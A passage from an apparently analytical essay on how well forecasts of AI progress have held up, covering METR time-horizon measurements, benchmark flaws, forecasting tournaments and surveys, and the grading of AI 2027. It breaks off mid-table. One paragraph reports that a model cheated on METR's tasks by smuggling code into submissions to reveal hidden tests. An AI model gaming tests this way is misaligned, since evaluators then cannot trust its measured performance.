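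The sources are just as concentrated. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. Weighting each source by its share of the results, Costa calculates that the record is about as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. A fault in METR's tasks or methods would affect all 52 results.

That percentage probably overstates how much AI forecasting in general depends on METR. Costa chose systems partly to compare compute with time horizons, so METR's results were bound to be prominent. The figure of 52 also equals two results for each of 26 systems, at success rates of 50% and 80%, and such pairs are not separate evidence. He describes the sample as an audit, not a census, and lists four known omissions. The lack of compute figures for closed systems is a more reliable finding, because anyone can check it system by system.

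### When the measuring instrument changes

In January 2026, METR moved from version 1.0 of its task suite to version 1.1. Costa compared the seven systems in his sample that have results from both versions, using this equation:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, every horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Costa's estimate of β is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, each doubling on the old scale is about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of seven months therefore becomes 5.8 months, even though no AI system has changed. The ends of the interval give doubling times of 6.9 and 5.0 months.

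METR's revision made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimated time horizon of the weaker model and raised that of the stronger one. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to 214, so the gap between them grew from 4.7 doublings to 5.9. The trend changed even though, according to METR, the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals.

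A forecaster who in 2025 predicted three more doublings on the old scale should therefore expect to see about 3.6 on the new one. If she ignores the change, she will conclude that AI beat her forecast by more than half a doubling. She could convert her forecast with Costa's equation, but seven systems are too few to estimate β precisely. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 systems measured on both versions to reliably detect a β that differs from 1 by 10%. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, because some were no longer public, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. An organisation that plans to replace a test should run both versions on a broad set of models before the older ones become unavailable.

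Comparing results across benchmarks is even harder. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope was 0.98 with scores converted to log-odds, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. On the log-odds scale, MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder version of MMLU, but on the other two scales it also widens the differences between systems. Six systems are too few to show which description is right.

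### The upper limit of the time horizon

METR can only locate a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, if the model fails some of the tasks. Once the model solves many of the hardest ones, the suite no longer shows where that point is. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A baseline of either 6 or 60 hours would have been compatible with that result. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

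When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, it found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup (METR, 2026). For example, the model smuggled code into intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. The time horizon therefore depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated. The last column of the table gives the score for an invented baseline of 40 hours.

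| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Error of a 40-hour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.8 doublings too high |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.8 doublings too low |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 2.7 doublings too low |

The same baseline is far too high, slightly too low or far too low, depending on a rule that few forecasters would have thought to specify. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

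METR didn't consider any of the three values robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a sensible way to assess a model's dangers, but a forecaster can't use the judgement to test whether the trend continued, because METR assumed that it had when making the judgement.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour notice therefore describes the older suite. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered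 none of the designs useful. A forecaster whose baseline used the older suite now has to decide whether the new tasks count as part of what she was forecasting.

She could also use a different source. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that records of real work inside AI companies are a better guide. He reports that, in OpenAI's internal data, the length of tasks that models complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. The two sources measure different things, and staff may give models harder work as they improve, which would hold the internal figure down. But a baseline could easily pass on one source and fail on the other, so a forecaster who names her source only after seeing the results is in effect choosing whether her baseline passes.

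### Faulty benchmarks

Some benchmarks contain errors that are discovered only after forecasters have used them for years. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs and uses automatic tests to check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

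Bad tests lower a score by marking correct work as wrong, while exposure to the answers raises it by letting a model pass without the skill being tested. A forecaster who predicted a score of 95% might therefore be wrong because the tests were broken, or right because the models had memorised solutions.

Epoch AI found errors in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected version, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Each solved problem in that tier now adds 2.3 percentage points instead of 2, and some of the problems are different. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 therefore can't be compared directly unless someone reruns the older models on the corrected set.

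A forecast made before such a correction needs a rule for which version to score it on. Using the original version keeps the question as the forecaster understood it, but rewards anyone who happened to predict the effect of the faults. The corrected version is closer to what the forecaster meant to predict, but its publisher may have dropped problems that would have decided the result. If the models are still available, it is safest to report both scores and treat the forecast as settled only if they agree.

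## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2021, several groups have forecast AI progress using fixed questions and deadlines, and enough of those deadlines have passed to score the forecasts. Most forecasters expected lower benchmark scores than AI systems achieved. On other subjects, they erred in both directions.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's account, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes four stages of discussion among 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

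The institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about how well AI systems would do on a test. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcome, as reported in the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
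|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the gold medal is almost the same as the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these four probability ratios gives about 65. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now put 98% of that trust in the experts. But all four results depended on the same improvement in language models. If they count as only one independent observation, the experts' share falls to about 74%.

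The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, while a comparison sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts' advantage on AI therefore didn't come from being better forecasters in general.

The participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Making every technology forecast more optimistic would have improved the AI forecasts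 but made these worse.

Individual participants did not beat either of two simple baselines, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. The median of their answers was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat "no change" but not that it beat the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on both. A "no change" forecast would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

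### Two years of forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a smaller experiment a year before the tournament. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They predicted 12.7% on MATH for 2022, and the result was 50.3%. One system, Google's Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50% in mid-2022.

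Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that simply combining two existing systems would give 74.2%.

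Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the 2022 tournament's experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence because it rests on two questions. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by Metaculus's probability that their 2024 forecasts would prove far too low. The accuracy report later also ranked the experts above the superforecasters on those benchmarks.

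Some of Hypermind's error may have come from its software. As one participant remembered it, the previous year's interface had capped how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters couldn't express as much uncertainty as they felt. He also thought that showing the current score had drawn uninformed forecasters towards it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, invited its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 people who took part. Most said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were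 a much narrower group than the tournament's participants.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores on some benchmarks. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
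| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
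| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating | Low | 65% chance | Yes | – |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating | Medium | 40% chance | Category removed | – |

On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the median forecasts missed by 7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, an average of 10.1. A forecast of "no change" from the original starting scores would have missed by 39.9 points on average. The skill score is:

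1 − 10.1/39.9 ≈ 0.75

Starting from the scores after o3, "no change" would have missed by only 30.3 points, and the skill score falls to 0.67.

Even a score of 0.67 overstates the forecasters' skill, mainly because anyone who expected substantial progress would have beaten "no change". The revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, yet its skill score was 0.66, about the same as for the benchmarks. Measured in doublings, the forecast was 0.93 too low, whereas "no change" would have been 2.69 too low.

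The timing of o3's announcement also helped the forecasters. The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 275 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard, or two-thirds, answered after the announcement. They could see that scores on two of the benchmarks had just jumped, so comparing their forecasts with the older scores gives them credit for progress they already knew about.

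The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, because pooling two groups of forecasters happened to cancel most of the error. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents explained that the tasks had looked hard and that they hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, and the faulty tests that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of the error.

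Respondents judged their uncertainty about benchmarks quite well. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome. But they all forecast the same five results, so slightly different results could have changed that average a lot. Their intervals for revenue were clearly too narrow.

### Misses on revenue, public concern and risk

The three companies' combined revenue grew much faster than respondents expected. The question asked for annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but some respondents may have predicted the year's total instead. Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the gap, because the survey gave an annualised starting figure, so anyone who applied a growth rate to it would have reached an annualised answer.

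The starting figure was out of date because it was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better estimate for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the better figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion but still far below it. The companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, so the outdated figure explains only part of the error.

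Respondents made the opposite mistake on public concern, forecasting too large a rise. Their median forecast was that the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem would rise to 2%, but it rose to about 0.6%. A forecast of no change would have been off by roughly 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was off by 1.4, about seven times as much. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to capture the public's attention.

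The median probabilities for the three scored risk ratings give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents most underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the rating would also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met that condition. Three questions are too few to show that respondents were poorly calibrated. The outcomes also depended partly on how OpenAI applied and revised its rules, which is why nobody could score a further question about persuasion.

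Forecasters could rank highly even with some wrong predictions. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third, but she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark and predicted only about $17 billion in revenue.

### A statistical forecast of the same benchmarks

"No change" is a weak baseline, but a stronger one exists for three of the benchmarks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives a forecast for January 2026 based on past trends, without human judgement about individual benchmarks.

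The study compared six methods for forecasting benchmark scores. Two predicted a score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four used the date or the compute to predict a measure of general ability, then converted that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The measure was either a common factor extracted from many benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

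To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They then used each method to predict each later group from all the groups before it. The table gives the typical error for the best models (root mean square, in percentage points).

| Intermediate measure | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

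The common factor did best, but the researchers chose the Elo rating, which came second, because nearly every leading model had one. They used release dates because companies had stopped publishing compute figures.

They also had to decide how much help a model would get from the software around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, so they made a "low-elicitation" forecast for simple tools and a "high-elicitation" forecast for the best available. Only the high-elicitation forecast is comparable with the survey's outcomes, which come from the best published results. RE-Bench had no such data, and its forecast is low-elicitation.

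| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the statistical forecast missed by an average of 11.1 points and the survey median by 13.6. The survey's skill score falls from 0.75 to about −0.2 when the baseline is this forecast instead of "no change", which shows how much the score depends on the choice of baseline. Two benchmarks are too few to establish which forecast was better, and many respondents had answered before the paper came out in February 2025.

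The survey did far better on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, and the best model did so about a year before their central date. They had warned that their forecast might underestimate the models, because METR, which supplied the scores, hadn't tried hard to get the best performance out of them. The best model's result covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

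The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench had a root-mean-square error of about 12 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. Some increase was likely, because some of the backtest's forecasts were for only about two months ahead, while the real one was for almost a year ahead. The method also left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before answering, which became important during 2025. That omission would explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not why the SWE-bench forecast was too high.

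### METR's trend a year later

When METR first published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 60 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, roughly the seven-month pace that METR reported, the horizon should have reached about 3.2 hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out, just over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, 1.9 doublings above the trend's forecast.

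A forecast of "no change" would have been 3.6 doublings too low. Following the trend reduced that error by almost half, but the result was still poor for a forecast less than a year ahead. The new measurement has a wide interval, but even its lower end, about 5 hours, is above the trend's forecast of 3.2 hours, so measurement error alone probably can't explain the gap.

Part of the miss arose because METR changed its task suite between the two dates. By Costa's estimate, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one. Adjusting for this raises the forecast to about 4 hours and reduces the miss to 1.6 doublings. Given the half-yearly variation in METR's data that the earlier projection used, a one-year forecast typically misses by about 1.3 doublings, so a miss of 1.6 is larger than usual but not extraordinary. However, that estimate of the variation includes the fast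 growth of 2025, which makes the miss look more normal than it would have at the time.

A shorter fitting window would have given a much more accurate forecast. METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 gives a time horizon of about 15 hours for February 2026, only a third of a doubling too high. However, METR published that figure in January 2026, a few days before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and had fitted it to the models released during 2025. It shows that growth was faster than the long-run trend, but it doesn't show that a forecaster in early 2025 could have known the right rate.

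Some forecasters expected faster growth. In April 2025, *AI 2027* used a starting doubling time of 4.5 months for the horizon at an 80% success rate. Applying that rate to the 50% horizon gives about 5.8 hours, roughly half the actual value.

### Forecasts for 2026 that have begun to resolve

In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was just under five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few more because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above roughly 40.

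Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. That suite can't be used to test either forecast, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

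Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index has held up better. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026, based on extending the index's recent growth. Epoch AI's September trend line reaches about 170 at the start of 2027.

Cotra also named ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of the year, giving five of them about an 80% chance each and the other five about 20%. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them on 13 August with the help of two AI models. Among the likelier five, AI systems had completed a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. They seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video, but it was unclear whether they could organise a child's birthday party. Among the other five, it was arguable whether they could write a publishable mathematics paper,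 and they were far from being able to plan a wedding.

She concluded that AI was becoming able to do such tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count is also consistent with her being well calibrated, since her probabilities implied about four successes by December among the more likely tasks and one among the others. She acknowledged that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

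The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was further off. In a late 2025 survey reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

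The jump came from only a few more solved problems. A reader pointed out that the set had just 15. Each of the four leading models had solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points, so the 2026 forecast was about three problems too low.

The panel's spring 2026 forecasts may also prove too low. For the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that three days before the survey closed, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The medians could still be right only if the record hardly moved for the rest of the year.

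### Which quantities and methods did better

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but had still forecast too little, as had he. AI company leaders were mostly the exception. Developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. *AI 2027* also predicted too much, with progress at first about 65% as fast as it had forecast. This ranking covers one unusually fast period, which favours forecasters who habitually predict fast progress.

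Benchmark scores were easier to forecast a year ahead than revenue or time horizons, partly because the scores have a maximum. A score that starts at 55% can rise by at most 45 points, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Revenue and time horizons have no maximum, and a wrong growth rate can soon put a forecast off by a factor of two or four. The Epoch index has no maximum either, but it combines many benchmarks, so a surprise on one of them moves it less.

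Public opinion and politics have been harder still to forecast. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that Kokotajlo wrote before *AI 2027*. Most of its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo argues that forecasters succeeded on capabilities largely by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic charts, a method that often can't be applied to politics. The survey's wrong forecast of public concern fits this explanation.

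The median of many people's answers was more reliable than a typical individual's answer. There is no clear evidence that the medians from the tournament or the survey were more accurate than a trend forecast, but the accuracy of a trend forecast depended on the trend chosen. Extending recent growth has worked so far for the Epoch index, while extending METR's full history gave a time horizon about a quarter of the true one.

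Sarma and colleagues suggest using near-term results like these to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve the most weight. The evidence so far gives little support for this. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists; superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

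## Revising a baseline when events depart from it

When a baseline turns out too high or too low, a forecaster can keep the path it describes and change how fast she expects events to move along it. Or she can keep several possible paths and change the probability she gives each one. The two methods can produce quite different forecasts from the same data. Sometimes neither is enough, and she has to write a new baseline.

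### Grading the first year of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) keeps the path and changes the speed. The team wrote a detailed trajectory, waited, and then checked whether events were roughly on track or had gone in another direction. Since they were roughly on track, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, so that it could slow down the rest of the forecast to match. It calls this estimate a pace multiplier:

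pace multiplier = speed of real progress / speed in the scenario

A multiplier of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so if we assume a steady rise in the scenario, the multiplier is about 0.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

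The project graded 15 numerical predictions using data up to the end of 2025. Averaging within each subject area first and then across areas gave multipliers between 0.58 and 0.66, and the project chose roughly 0.65 as its headline figure. Without grouping by subject area, the mean across the 15 predictions is 0.75 and the median is 0.84.

The direct averages are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged about 0.53. The project prefers the lower figure because its main uncertainty is how capable AI will be for a given amount of compute, and it can track capability directly. That is a good reason, but the lower figure depends on how the project sorted its predictions into areas. Merging two slow areas into one would raise the average even if the result for each prediction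 stayed the same.

The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. As predicted, AI agents that could order a meal or add up a month's expenses appeared in 2025 and struggled to attract users. But the top American developers were closer together than in the scenario, at most about two months apart instead of three to nine. Some descriptions, such as developers giving their models a written set of rules, were already true when *AI 2027* came out, so they are weak evidence of foresight.

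### One time horizon, two grades

The project reported two multipliers for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, comparing the same measurements with two different forecasts. The graph that the team published in April 2025 contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as its curve. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the team's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story.

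The fairer grade for what the team told the public is 0.66, because readers saw the faulty graph. The other curve is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the scenario still holds. But the model produces many trajectories, so a forecaster who can pick one after seeing the data has some control over her own grade.

The choice of baseline will matter more for 2026. The old model's central run reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (roughly 120 hours) by the end of the year. The project's newer model can also follow the scenario's timetable, but its time horizon by then is about a working year (roughly 2,000 hours). A result of 500 hours would therefore be well ahead of the old model's forecast and well behind the newer model's.

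### From a multiplier to new dates

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after the scenario came out in April 2025. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which is how the project gets a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation with the other multipliers.

| Pace multiplier | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
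|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest average across areas) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 (headline figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 1.04 (time horizon, model's central run) | December 2026 | November 2027 |

The project then adjusted the dates again because it expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. It set its newer model to reproduce the 0.65 dates without a slowdown, then switched the slowdown back on, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out AI speeding up hardware research, which would make the takeoff earlier.

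Dividing the whole timetable by 0.65 assumes that the pace of 2025 will last. At that pace, the nine months to the end of 2025 covered about six months of the scenario, so events were only about three months behind. If events had then moved at the scenario's speed, full automation of coding would have come around April 2027, three months late instead of eleven.

The authors treated the result as one piece of evidence among several and did not adopt its dates. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the mid-2028 date from the grading. Kokotajlo also expected superintelligence to follow full automation of coding by about one year, not two.

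The multiplier therefore compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, not with its authors' beliefs by 2026. Progress could be slower than the scenario and still faster than their newer forecasts. This is why, in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland could move their forecast dates earlier after giving the scenario a grade of 0.65. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) announced a tentative plan to revise the forecasts every quarter. By the August update, Lifland's probability of superexponential growth had risen to about 90%, from 45% in the original model, a change in the shape of the path that a single multiplier cannot express.

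### Objections to the grade

The weakest grade that readers discussed, about 0.17, was for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI software research. One reader found this surprising because AI tools had improved so much in late 2025, and argued that the data were too poor to support any firm estimate. The AI Futures Project agreed that the grade was arguably too harsh. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. The team had therefore set its starting estimate too high, and its estimate for late 2025 was roughly the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

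A speed multiplier handles an error in the starting level badly. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 10% to 20% in nine months, but it actually rises from 2% to 10%. Uplift has grown by eight percentage points instead of ten, which is 80% of the predicted speed. But it has only just reached the scenario's starting value, so a grader who measures progress along the original path would give a multiplier of zero. The forecaster needs to correct the starting level separately from the speed.

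Other readers questioned the descriptive grades. One pointed out that the fictional model Agent-1 seems to have an 80% time horizon between a week and a month on the graph published with the scenario. No real model had come near that by the end of 2025, yet the project graded several statements about Agent-1 as broadly correct. Another objected to the claim that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The project had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic raising their risk levels, but the companies had done so partly as a precaution.

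The grade also went out of date quickly. It did not cover Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February 2026. The project doubted that including it would have changed the result much, but it did not yet know the model's time horizon. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted, but a few months after the grading, Lifland judged that valuations had caught up.

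The authors graded their own predictions, and several of their judgements could have gone another way, including how to group the predictions and how to estimate uplift. Not all of their choices favored the scenario, since they preferred the averages across areas, which were lower than the direct ones, and graded uplift harshly. They also published the spreadsheet, so an outsider can redo the calculation. For a stricter test, they would have fixed the list of predictions and the averaging rule in April 2025 and had someone else do the grading.

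A more basic problem is the assumption that reality will follow the scenario's path at a different speed. One reader expected reality to fall further behind every year, because technologies tend to level off as they mature. The 2025 results can't settle this, since they cover only the part of the scenario before AI does most AI research. A multiplier of 0.65 fits a later takeoff and a plateau equally well. The AI Futures Project thought it would be hard, even at the end of 2026, to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

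### Working backwards from a predicted date

The same arithmetic can turn a distant forecast into one that people can check sooner. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic said little about what should happen before then. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used *AI 2027* to fill in the intermediate steps.

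The article estimated that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at the point the scenario had placed in June 2025. In the scenario, powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point, in September 2027. Anthropic's date was only about 17 months after October 2025, so progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario.

On this compressed path, AI completes most day-long engineering tasks by March 2026, most two-week tasks by June, and most tasks lasting many months by September, and it fully automates research engineering by December. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. It expected AI in December 2026 to be about as capable as this path has it in March, and it put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at 6%.

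To make the path testable, the article suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon to estimate the length of task that AI can handle inside an AI company. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 would become 6 hours. That is close to the day-long tasks that the fast path places in March, and much earlier than Redwood Research expected tasks of that length. The evidence is weak because halving METR's interval for the model gives 2.5 to 33 hours, and the conversion was only a guess. The next milestone, two-week tasks, is even harder to check because it would correspond to a METR horizon of about 160 hours, ten times the length at which METR called its older task suite unreliable.

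### Changing the weight on each path

A forecaster who considers several paths can revise their probabilities with Bayes' rule. She multiplies each path's old weight by how likely the observed result was on that path, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%:

new weight ∝ old weight × likelihood of the result on that path

Suppose a forecaster considers three paths, on which the time horizon doubles once, twice or four times in the next six months, and gives them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. Her measurement errors are normally distributed, with a standard error of one doubling. Each path's likelihood is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the difference, in doublings, between the path's prediction and her measurement. Six months later, she measures three doublings.

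| Predicted doublings | Old weight | Distance | e^(−d²/2) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 9% |
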